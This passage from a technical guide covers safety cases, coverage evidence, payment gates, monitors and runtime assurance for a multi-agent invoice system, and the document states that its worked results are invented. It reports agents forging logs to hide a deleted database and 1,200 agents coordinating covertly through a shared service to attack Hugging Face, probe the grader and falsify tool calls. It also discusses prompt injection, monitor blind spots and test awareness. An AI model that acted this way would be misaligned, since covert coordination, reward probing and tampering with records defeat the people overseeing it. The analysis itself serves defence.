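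The monitor added less than its accuracy suggests. It caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark labeled as failures, but it was trained on the benchmark's labels, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. It caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations. A monitor for the invoice system would have the same problem if it were trained only on the bank's ledger, because a leak of bank details doesn't appear there. Huang shows more generally that a limit on bad outcomes doesn't limit rule violations unless someone also measures the violations that the outcome check misses.

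The four methods leave 49 runs unflagged. These runs may not be compliant, because each method checks for one kind of failure and all four would miss a different kind. The number also depends on Huang's choice to leave out a twentieth rule, which forbids putting text and a tool call in the same message. The agent broke that rule in 452 runs, so including it would leave at most four unflagged.

Seven of the 20 rules applied at least once and were never broken, so they are established only for these 456 runs. One of them, which allows at most one tool call per message, applied in every run. The upper bound on its violation rate is 2.6% with the 114 tasks as the units. Treating the runs as independent would lower the bound to 0.66%, but the four runs of each task are related. Both bounds assume that the tasks represent the work the agent will meet.

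Huang used simplified substitutes for published methods, all from papers Huang co-wrote, so the experiment tests the bookkeeping more than the checkers. A second program agreed with the rule checker on every rule in every run, but both relied on the same interpretation of the rules, so their agreement does not show that the interpretation was right.

### What a gate can guarantee

Huang also replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, which refused all of them. The gate flagged no new runs, but it makes compliance with the rule against restoring such lines an exact claim for the gated system. The original system still breaks that rule. The recordings don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so they provide no evidence about the other rules in the gated system.

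Even when the system reorganises itself, the gate on the payment tool makes the same comparison whichever agent calls the tool and however many agents have joined, so a tester can support a claim about the gate without sampling configurations.

The guarantee has two main conditions. Every payment call has to pass through the gate, and the information the gate checks has to still be in force when the payment happens. The company can meet the first condition by giving the bank credential only to the gate, so that a payment tool acquired at runtime cannot pay by itself. The tester then has to look for other copies of the credential and other routes to the bank.

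The second condition can fail if there is a delay between the check and the payment. Suppose the gate checks an invoice at ten o'clock, someone corrects the supplier's account at noon, and an employee approves the invoice at two. The payment goes to an account that is no longer in the records. The gate should repeat the check immediately before paying, and nobody should be able to change the request or the record between that check and the payment.

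A control outside the model doesn't necessarily provide an exact guarantee. Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had worked on an unprotected agent against three published system-level defences, using one in each of 351 scenarios. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still succeeded, though they had not been adapted to the defences. The defences also reduced the agent's performance on legitimate tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, so the invoice company should count how many legitimate payments its gate blocks.

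Even a perfect gate enforces only the rule it contains. The rule that compares bank accounts would allow a second payment of the same invoice or an email that reveals bank details. A gate also can't initiate actions, so it can't ensure that suppliers are paid on time. And a refusal may lead the agents to try something else. The coordinator could email the records vendor to ask for a "correction" to the supplier's account, and if the vendor agreed, the gate would approve the next request.

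That payment would have every required approval and still go to the wrong payee. The gate can guarantee that an account matches the record, but not that it belongs to the supplier. Huang likewise distinguishes a line whose recorded contract has ended from one whose contract has actually ended, and lists the second requirement as unaddressed in every version of the system. The invoice company could get some of the missing evidence by phoning the supplier before the first payment to any new account.

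## Using coverage evidence in a safety case

The invoice company's ledger holds several kinds of result, and someone has to decide whether together they justify putting the system into use. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers use safety cases to help make such decisions, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to a young debate about using them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe, which allows for some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so before the company reads the results, it has to state what losses it would accept.

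### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases contain claims, evidence and arguments. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that leads from the fact to the claim.

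For the invoice system, one claim is that no payment goes to any account other than the one in the supplier record. The evidence is a log showing that the gate refused 40 payment requests with altered account numbers. The argument is that every payment request must pass through the gate, which always checks the account number against the supplier record. The log alone doesn't show that the gate will refuse the next altered request, or that no request can reach the bank by another route.

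Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types that can overlap. They recommend combining different kinds of reasoning in one case. The argument about the gate is deductive, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. An argument from 300 failed attacks is inductive, so its conclusion can be false even if every test result is correct.

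The company could also argue by comparison that the agents pay no more fraudulent invoices than the clerks who did the job before. Lee and colleagues point out that the human and automated systems used as baselines were often never formally certified. The company would first have to find out how many fraudulent invoices its clerks paid.

### Recording doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, "A payment tool acquired at runtime might bypass the gate" identifies a step and something to check. "The attacker might be clever" is too vague because nobody can say what would answer it.

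The philosopher John Pollock distinguished reasons to think a conclusion false from reasons to think that it doesn't follow. In 2015, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute applied the idea to assurance cases, the broader family that includes safety cases, and used three kinds of defeater:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example | Possible answer |
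|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | the claim | the bank statement shows a payment to an unknown account | withdraw the claim, fix the system and test again |
| Undercutting | the argument | a second payment tool bypasses the gate | give the bank credential only to the gate |
| Undermining | the evidence | the tested gate ran an older version than the live one | repeat the test on the live version |

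The record for each defeater should state who raised it, which step of the argument it challenges, what answers it and who accepted the answer. An answer may be new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. An answer can also have its own defeaters. For example, if the company responds to a defeater by giving the bank credential only to the gate, a reviewer may ask whether an old backup script still contains a copy. An unanswered defeater stays in the safety case as part of the residual. The share of defeaters answered is another coverage figure, and like the others it leaves out doubts that nobody thought of.

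### The common argument from coverage

Reports that rely on coverage often argue like this:

1. These are the threats to the system.
2. Testers tried each threat, or the company mitigated it.
3. Therefore the system is acceptably secure.

The conclusion follows only if the tests had good results, and "tried" means only that they were run. Even with good results, the conclusion depends on four further premises that the report may not state.

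One is that the list is complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, which appeared during limited internal use of a model. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. Some omissions are hard to notice even in a full record of a run. Huang gives the example of true facts selected to mislead. The mail reader might correctly report that a supplier exists, the order number is real and the price matches, but omit that the invoice is a copy of one the company paid last month. A checker that verified each statement would find no error.

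Separately compiled lists, entries derived from the inventory, and a red team that works without the list can all provide evidence that the list of techniques is complete, but they can't prove it. The company doesn't always need to assume completeness. For example, a claim about the gate that compares bank accounts doesn't depend on a complete list, because the gate works the same way whatever technique produced the request.

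The argument also assumes that each test represents its threat. Huang applies the results of adversarial tests to the attacks the testers used, and doesn't extend them to ordinary operation without a further argument. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, says that an adversary can exploit the gap between evidence and the claims people base on it.

Logs that show how far each attack got help support this premise, as do tests by an adaptive attacker. The tester can also put a known flaw back into the test copy, for example by removing the gate and lending the payments agent the mail tool. If the test attacks can't steal money from that vulnerable copy, their failure against the repaired system is only weak evidence that the repair works.

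The third premise, that threats do not combine, is false for many systems. Schneider draws attack trees, which join steps with "and" if an attacker needs all of them and with "or" if any one is enough. A defender can stop an "and" branch by blocking any one step, but must block every alternative under an "or". Schneider also checks whether any session gives an agent all three of confidential data, text written by outsiders and a channel for sending data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

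The invoice system's coordinator has all three. It receives bank details from the records agent and summaries of strangers' emails from the mail reader, and it can send mail. Schneider recommends removing one of the three. The coordinator mainly reports to staff, so the company could restrict its outgoing mail to company addresses. Evidence about combinations can come from tests of whole chains, or from a tree in which every branch passes through a control that has blocked an action in testing.

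Finally, the argument holds only if the deployed system is the one the testers examined. Huang defines a deployment by its model and settings, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and treats a change to any of these as a new deployment. Lee and colleagues note that a company using another firm's model may not control updates to it, or even hear about them. The company can record a fingerprint of each component it holds during testing and check that the live system's fingerprints match before sign-off. For a model it rents, the company depends on the provider's version number.

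Two identical systems can still behave differently if the model in one recognises that it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI suggests that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. The invoice tester could make the test mailbox look like the real one, with ordinary invoices and realistic names, and check the agents' recorded reasoning for signs that they suspected a test.

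### A better argument for the invoice system

Suppose the company forbids the payments agent to hold the mail tool, in response to the path its testers found. A reviewer then raises the defeater that the payments agent can still borrow the web-fetching tool, and that a supplier's website can also contain hostile text. The company forbids the agent to borrow that tool too. Fixing these two of the 12 free switches reduces the permitted configurations from 4,096 to 1,024.

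Lee and colleagues recommend conditional claims, which state the context and assumptions under which they hold. The company could write:

> An outsider who controls only the text of incoming mail and suppliers' web pages cannot make the system pay an account that differs from the supplier record in any of the 1,024 permitted configurations, however many attempts the outsider makes. If the outsider runs the named attack program for up to 50 attempts, the chance that the system makes any other payment the company does not owe is at most 1%, averaged over those configurations.

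The claim specifies the protected property, the attacker, the configurations and the effort. It has two sentences because the gate and the tests support conclusions of different strength. The results below are invented.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments go only to accounts in the supplier records | only the gate holds the bank credential, and it refused every altered account | someone may have changed the record | staff phone the supplier before the first payment to a new account |
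| Other wrong payments are rare | 300 adaptive searches of up to 50 attempts each, in randomly chosen configurations, caused none | a person may find attacks that the program can't | unanswered; a daily limit in the gate caps the loss |
| The system stays in its permitted configurations | the gateway, the message service and the program that runs the agents refused every forbidden change | an administrator may edit the rules | the gate stops all payments after an edit until a second person approves it |
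| Staff can stop a wrong payment in time | a monitor flagged 38 of 40 planted wrong payments before the bank's evening transfer | the planted payments may be easier to spot than real ones | unanswered |

Under Huang's rules for combining evidence, an exact claim adds no risk as long as its assumptions hold, so the total stays at the 1% from the searches. The monitor doesn't reduce this total. Its 5% miss rate comes from 40 payments that the testers planted, and the payments an attacker causes could be mostly of the kind it misses, so the company can't justify multiplying 1% by 5% and reporting 0.05%.

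Because the claim is "averaged over those configurations," it can also hold when one of them is unsafe. If only one of the 1,024 configurations allows duplicate payments, 300 searches in randomly chosen configurations have a 75% chance of never testing that one. Even in that configuration, the gate prevents payments to the wrong account, but it allows a duplicate payment to the right one.

The safety case should therefore end with a residual:

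- a person who finds attacks the program can't write, or who keeps trying after 50 attempts
- a weakness that exists in only a few configurations
- an attacker who controls the message service
- bank details that leave by email, which the claim doesn't mention
- wrong payments that nobody intended, for example through goal drift

Dykstra's conditions for acting responsibly on partial understanding include making unknowns visible and assigning responsibility, so each entry needs a named person who can accept it or pay to reduce it. An agent can't fill that role because, as Dykstra notes, its approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system is designed to assign responsibility.

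### Evidence with a common source

Four kinds of evidence make a stronger argument than one only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two test programs each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if both programs use the same threat list, and 8% of attacks use techniques that aren't on it, both miss all of those attacks, so adding the second program reduces the share of missed attacks only from 10% to about 8%.

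In Huang's 456 customer-service runs, the failure monitor flagged 183 runs and the benchmark's own score flagged 231. If the two were unrelated, both would have flagged about 93 of the same runs (183 × 231 / 456). They both flagged 161 because the monitor was trained on the benchmark's labels, and Huang counts sources that share labels as a single piece of evidence. The rule checker flagged 338 runs, including 178 that the benchmark's score also flagged. This is close to the 171 expected by chance, so the rule checker was measuring something different.

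Shared models cause the same problem. All four invoice agents use one language model, so an instruction that works on the mail reader may well work on the coordinator, and requiring both to approve a payment gives much less protection than two independent checks. Similarly, using one judge model to grade both fixed and adaptive tests can make both sets of results look better than they are, for example if it accepts a polite refusal as proof that nothing happened. Checking the simulated bank's ledger avoids this error because the ledger records whether a payment was made.

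Controls can also share a data source. If the gate and the monitor both read the supplier records, one false record makes both fail. The evidence entries in Huang's ledger have a lineage field, where the company can note the list, model, labels and grader used to produce each result. A reviewer can then group results with common origins before deciding how much evidence they add.

Independent reviewers help for the same reason. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A safety case citing this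 review would have independent evidence of the vulnerabilities but only OpenAI's word for the fixes.

### Whether the exercise is worth it

People who favour safety cases say that writing them reveals omissions. A contributor quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes a risk in which one copy of a model becomes hostile and persuades the other copies. The contributor was considering the remedy, a mix of models with different weaknesses, only because they had tried to imagine a comprehensive safety case. The same reasoning applies to the four invoice agents, which share a model.

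A written safety case is also useful after release. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, gives the example of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) posted on social media. The team responding to it can check whether the safety case already covers it and whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. If a new injection technique appears, the invoice company could look up which of its claims depend on the agents resisting it and which depend only on the gate.

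Critics reply that people fill in the table and stop thinking. The best-known example is a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had turned the work into a "tickbox" exercise. They had left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

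The Nimrod case supports part of both views. The gaps were documented, so a reviewer could have found them, but documenting them didn't prevent the accident. A company can check its own process for the same problem by asking whether an open entry has ever delayed a release. If none has, the table probably doesn't affect release decisions.

### What certification and developers require

AIUC-1 is an audited standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and OWASP has compared it with its own Top 10. Schneider describes it as having about fifty requirements under six principles. An accredited auditor issues a certificate that is valid for one year, with retests every quarter. The standard also changes every quarter.

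Core controls apply by default, but supplemental ones are audited only if the company opts in, so a company can decline all of them and still pass. A signed Statement of Applicability lists the controls that the auditor will examine, and coverage is measured against that list. The requirement for adversarial testing, B001, is a primary match for only two of OWASP's ten risks, goal hijacking and memory poisoning. Other requirements may involve tests, but a certificate alone doesn't show that anyone attacked the system in all ten ways.

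OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements. Schneider compared them with the July 2026 release:

| Area | Core | Supplemental | Still absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication between agents | mutual authentication | signed messages | protection against replayed messages |
| Agent identity and containment | – | verifiable identity for each agent; no silent inheritance of permissions | kill switches |
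| Supply chain | – | signed code; checks for changed tool definitions | signed tool manifests; version control for prompts |
| Cascading failures | rate limits, transaction caps | – | separation of planning from execution |
| Tool infrastructure | list of allowed MCP servers; log of every tool call | record of delegations | comparison of what tools advertise with what they can do |
| Runtime monitoring | monitoring of agents' actions | sandboxing; checks before execution | – |
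| Resource and cost abuse | quotas for each tool | – | monitoring of abnormal spending |
| Input and output formats | validation of outputs | validation of tool inputs and outputs | enforced formats between agent and model |

Several of these gaps matter to the invoice company. In a replay, an attacker could resend a genuine payment request. The account number would be right, so the request would pass the gate and the company would pay the same invoice twice. The optional item on inherited permissions concerns what a second mail reader is allowed to do when it starts. Schneider also warns that if controls are later aligned with the standard, a protection added only because of the attack tree may be removed. He therefore recommends starting from the attack paths, deciding which controls are needed to address them, and using the certificate as evidence for some of those controls.

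Official advice on how to write AI safety cases is still tentative. Discussing its 2024 sketches, UK AISI said it was unsure how much structure suits them, and that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results. It advised against expecting high confidence from the sketches.

Some developers now want safety cases for their own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its results. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

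According to The Indian Express, the guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents did, repeated attacks on the sandbox by models from the training run, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They do not cover internal or external deployment, so they set no testing standard for a company that buys a model and builds agents with it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases and a safety review before each new stage of development among the processes the company had introduced. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September proposals would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be far ahead of current practice. These are a developer's own rules, and the invoice company can best use them as a list of questions for its model supplier.

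### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a coverage claim can ask its author these questions. The second column gives answers that should delay approval.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What is the figure a percentage of, and which version of the list? | "All known threats" |
| Who removed entries from the total, and why? | "They weren't applicable" |
| What had to happen for an entry to count as tested? | "We ran a prompt for it" |
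| How many of the tested attacks succeeded, and what harm did they do? | "The report only gives coverage" |
| Would the test have caught a flaw that you know existed? | "We never tried it on a vulnerable version" |
| What could the attacker see, change and spend? | "We used a standard set of attacks" |
| Which permitted configurations did the tests reach, and through which changes? | "The system was in its normal state" |
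| Which attacks combine several entries? | "Each threat has its own control" |
| Which results share a list, model, label set or grader? | "Five tools agree" |
| How does the live system differ from the tested one? | "Only the model has changed" |
| Which doubts are still open, and who accepted them? | "There are none" |

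## Keeping the evidence valid after the system changes

Once the invoice system is in use, its language model, its tools and the outside services it relies on will keep changing. Dykstra warns that a new model, an edited prompt or a changed setting can invalidate a claim that was well supported the day before. Repeating every test after every change would take a lot of computing, since the 300 adaptive searches alone can take 15,000 runs. The company therefore needs a way to decide which results it can still use.

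### Keep, re-test or withdraw

The company first works out what changed by comparing the live system's fingerprints and version numbers with those in the test records. It then finds every cell in the coverage table, and every claim in the safety case, whose evidence depended on the changed item. For each one it makes one of three decisions:

| Decision | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
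| Keep | nothing the result depended on has changed, or someone records why the change can't affect it | the status stays, with the date and the reason |
| Re-test | the change could alter the result | the status becomes "possible, untested" until a new result arrives |
| Withdraw | a fact behind the claim is no longer true | the claim leaves the safety case, and the agents lose any permission that depended on it |

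After the system changes, a successful attack should count as evidence for longer than a failed one. If an attack worked on the old model and fails on the new one, it may only need different wording, so its row should stay open until an adaptive attacker has also failed.

The lists of what each result depended on may be incomplete. The company can check them by re-running a few of the tests whose results it decided to keep. If one gives a different result, its list is probably missing something, and other results with the same list need checking.

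### A new model version

All four agents share one language model, so a new version affects every path that depends on how an agent responds. The company has to repeat the 300 searches. It can still use the gate's refusals and the refusals of forbidden configuration changes as evidence, because software outside the model produced them. The monitor that flagged 38 of 40 planted payments needs retesting only if it runs on the same model.

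If the company uses a comparison to carry its old results over to the changed system, the argument depends on how well the tests represent real use. Lee and colleagues give this caution about an example in which a new model is judged probably safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. A provider's benchmarks are unlikely to include this company's tools and message routes.

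Comparing the new version with the old one can still save work. The testers can first replay the attacks that came closest to succeeding against the old version. If one now works, they can fix the problem before running a full series. If none works, they still need 300 new clean searches to restore the 1% bound, since 100 would support a bound of only 3%.

The old version can stay in service during these tests if the provider still offers it. If not, an employee could approve every payment until the tests finish. Dykstra recommends this kind of adjustment, reducing an agent's authority as the evidence weakens.

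### A reworded tool description

Suppose the records vendor rewords the description of the query tool. The configuration is still one of the 1,024 permitted ones, but the agents now read text that nobody at the company has approved. The company should treat this as a departure from its rules, and the gateway should block the tool until a person has compared the two wordings.

If that person approves the new wording, the company has to find the tests that used the old wording. Its rules let any of the four agents hold the query tool, and no agent holds it in only 64 of the 1,024 configurations. On average, 281 of the 300 randomly placed searches would therefore have involved an agent that read the old description. The company also has to re-test the attack path that starts from a rewritten description. The gate's refusals remain valid, but staff should check recent edits to the supplier records,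 because whoever changed the description may also control the vendor's server.

Under Huang's definition, the edited system would be a new deployment, so the 1% bound would lapse even if the vendor had only corrected a spelling mistake. The company could reasonably run a smaller test after such an edit, as long as the safety case states that the old bound is assumed to hold for the new wording. If the company expects frequent edits, the testers can use several wordings in the original searches, and the bound then covers the set of wordings they drew from.

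### A newly discovered agent

Suppose a supplier launches an agent that answers questions about its invoices, and the mail reader finds the Agent Card on the supplier's website. The rules allow the mail reader to read suppliers' websites. If the coordinator then tries to contact the new agent and the message service refuses, the company can keep all its evidence and add a record of this refusal.

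If a message gets through, the system has left its permitted configurations. The company then has to withdraw its claim that the controls keep the system within those configurations, along with the 1% bound, which is an average over them. The gate's refusals are still valid evidence if only the gate holds the bank credential. Before payments resume, someone has to close the route and either check the agents' histories and the shared memory for text from the outsider or clear them.

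The company might instead allow the new agent. Hostile text could then enter in four ways instead of three, which raises the number of combinations of entry and harm from 9 to 12. An optional route between the coordinator and the new agent doubles the permitted configurations to 2,048, and the old searches covered only the half without that route. The rate of wrong payments in the other half could be as high as 100%, so the upper bound on the average rate rises from 1% to 50.5%. Another 300 clean searches in the new half would bring it back to about 1%, with at least 90% confidence.

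### Telling a permitted change from a departure

A monitor needs the current rules and a record of what the agents actually did, including over routes that no diagram shows.

| What to record | Permitted in the invoice system | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's start, and what started it | the four original agents | a fifth agent |
| Each tool call, with the caller, the server's address and the description's fingerprint | the coordinator borrows the query tool | the payments agent reads mail |
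| Each message, with its sender and recipient | the mail reader writes to the coordinator | the mail reader writes to the payments agent |
| Each change to anything that several agents can read | the records agent writes to the shared memory | another agent leaves text where others will find it |
| Each change to the rules, and who approved it | an edit that a second person has approved | an edit without approval |

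*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that records each event's type, time, contents and hash. Each hash also depends on the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. If the company stores the latest hash where the agents can't write, it can detect the change even if someone recalculated the later hashes, but it still can't detect an event that nobody logged.

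The gateway and the message service should write the log, because agents can create false records. Ng and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. Ng and colleagues also distinguish "hard" evidence, which software can verify without trusting the model, from "soft" evidence, which relies on the model's own output. For example, a fingerprint that the gateway calculates is hard evidence of which description an agent received, while the agent's statement that it used the approved tool is soft evidence.

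Dykstra also proposes measuring invalidation latency, the time it takes to recognise that old evidence no longer applies. An auditor changes something, such as a prompt or a tool permission, and times the response. Suppose the invoice tester rewords a tool description in the test copy, and the affected cells in the coverage table are marked two days later. If the same delay followed a change to the live system, it would process 300 invoices on outdated evidence, at 150 a day. The auditor can also cut off one of the logs to check whether a monitor that receives no data reports that nothing is wrong.

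### Safety cases that change during operation

Engineers have faced a similar problem with self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings or components as conditions change. A common design, MAPE-K, monitors the system, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. Zabolotnii cites work by Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues on dynamic assurance cases, in which software updates some of the evidence while the system runs. Lee and colleagues similarly want to link the claims in an AI safety case to live measurements. For example, the invoice company could reopen its claim about wrong payments whenever suppliers dispute more than a set number of payments in a week.

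These methods update an argument about the whole system. Zabolotnii's runtime assurance contract instead applies current evidence to the decision whether to allow one particular action. It adapts the agent's authority.

Suppose the payments agent wants to pay an invoice for €6,000, and the rules require a person's approval above €5,000. Under such a contract, software outside the model would proceed as follows:

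1. It looks up the action in the rules, which allow it, require a review or forbid it. Here they require a review.
2. It checks that the agent may do this task with its present model version.
3. It runs the mandatory checks, such as whether the supplier record is current and whether a qualified reviewer can answer before the deadline. Each check returns pass, fail or unknown.
4. If a check fails, the software may correct the problem and try again, for example by refreshing the supplier record. The number of retries is limited, and after that it can only ask a person, wait or stop.
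5. A reviewer approves the payment on the basis of specific versions of the invoice, the rules and the components.
6. Immediately before the payment, the software runs the checks again. It pays only if all of them pass and nothing the reviewer approved has changed.

A good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. Some systems instead add up weighted risk signals and refuse an action when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii tests an example with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, where no single signal can cause a refusal, however clear the danger. For yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, Zabolotnii proves that adding up weights always gives the same result as refusing whenever any signal fires only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. With a higher threshold, the action would go ahead when only the signal with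 the smallest weight fires.

### What the tests found, and what they cost

Zabolotnii tested the mandatory checks on files that a coding agent proposed to write, using 87 constructed faults and 87 harmless cases. The checks missed seven faults at first and none after a revision, but the revised checks were tested on the same cases that had exposed the gaps. In the separately written set, the checks missed 35 of 79 faults. Some of these were outside what the detectors were supposed to catch, and two reflected errors in the test. After accounting for these, the checks still missed 16 of 62 faults, or 26%.

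An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases. An internal review found that most were near-copies, including one template per class repeated twenty times. Zabolotnii then rebuilt the set so that each case tested a different mechanism. The invoice tester could likewise accidentally inflate a coverage figure by counting 20 versions of one email as 20 attacks.

Another test, more relevant to systems that change, uses 18 short sequences in which the rules, the context or the reviewer's availability may change before the final action. The full contract gave the intended answer in all 18. A version that still accepted old approvals after a change got 13 right, and one that used only the current checks got 12. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the answers, so the test shows that the design does what its author intended, but not how often such situations arise.

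In a further trial with 24 simulated software updates, the contract's decisions matched those of two language-model judges on all 72 attempted actions, as did those of an ordinary program that also tracked versions and approvals. The invoice company could therefore build the same tracking into its existing software without adopting the full framework.

Refusals of harmless work seem infrequent, at two of the 87 harmless cases and one of 45 in the separately written set. If the same 2% rate applied to 150 legitimate invoices a day, staff would have to sort out about three. That rate comes from coding cases, though, so the company has to measure its own. Completed reviews in the simulation took an average of 1.84 time steps, which can't be converted into minutes. Zabolotnii didn't measure delays in a working system, and acknowledges that refusing by default can do harm, for instance by delaying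 medical care.

### Whether people can keep up

Dykstra points out that organisations pace meetings, sign-offs and audits to match human work, and that agents can produce changes faster than those processes can handle. Suppose the invoice system changes 30 times a day and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews then take ten hours a day, so one person working eight hours falls further behind every day and may start approving changes without reading them.

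The company could approve a set of changes in advance. If 24 of the 30 daily changes stay within configurations it has already tested, reviewing the remaining six takes two hours. This works only if the evidence for the whole set is good, so the company spends less time on reviews but more on testing. People also have to write the rules, and Dykstra insists that the agents have no part in setting the limits on their own authority.

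The company can also slow the system down to the reviewers' pace, as Zabolotnii's contract does when nobody is available to review. This protects the quality of the review but can create pressure to weaken the rule, because people notice late payments more easily than fraud that a careful review prevented.

Checks can also be automated. In its technical report on a break-in by its own agents, OpenAI recommends using AI agents to attack a system continually and check that its security guarantees still hold. But Dykstra cautions that a tester that shares the system's prompts, tools and data adds little independence. The invoice company could let software withdraw evidence automatically, since a mistaken withdrawal would only cause a delay, but require a person to restore it.

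### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and ran them in separate sandboxes, without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked.

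The agents had no messaging tool, but they all got software packages from the same internal service. As METR understands it, nobody had explicitly designed that service to prevent users from communicating through it. It was wrong to assume that agents without a messaging tool can't affect one another, because anything one agent can change and another can read works as a message route, whatever its purpose.

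The separate agents had become a multi-agent system with a coordinator that nobody had appointed. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

If OpenAI had kept a coverage table like the invoice company's, the discovery of the board would have affected several kinds of evidence:

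| Evidence | Problem | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks between agents ruled out because no route exists | the shared service is a route | withdraw |
| Tests of whether one agent can escape its sandbox | agents can use one another's discoveries | re-test with a group |
| Bounds calculated from many independent runs | the runs can affect one another | withdraw |
| Scores for what a model can do alone | other agents may have helped | re-test in isolation |

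Dependence between runs can greatly weaken a statistical bound. If 1,200 independent runs contain no successful attack, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.25% at 95% confidence. If all the runs share a message board, they may have to count as a single trial, which would raise the bound to 95%.

One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent use an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Another came on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to an evaluation whose agents were using such a board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages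 were. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

The repair blocked the routes that the agents had used but left the assumption of isolation in place. In May, withdrawing all the evidence that relied on isolation would have given OpenAI a reason to delay the evaluations until it had tested whether one agent could leave anything for another to find. Repairing the service also couldn't undo what the model had learned. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

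The account of the early warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it describes these agents as often unreliable.

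METR and OpenAI also describe tampering with records differently. METR found small-scale falsification of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Logs from the network and the shared service would help resolve such differences if the agents could not change them.

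OpenAI's technical report concludes that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so it may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

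The invoice company's table contains the same assumption about communication. The message service blocks direct messages from the mail reader to the records agent, but both agents may have the tool that fetches web pages. If a supplier's website displays text that visitors submit, one agent could leave a message there for the other, and the message service would have no record of it. The company could limit the tool to a fixed list of pages, then test whether either agent can still leave text that the other can read.
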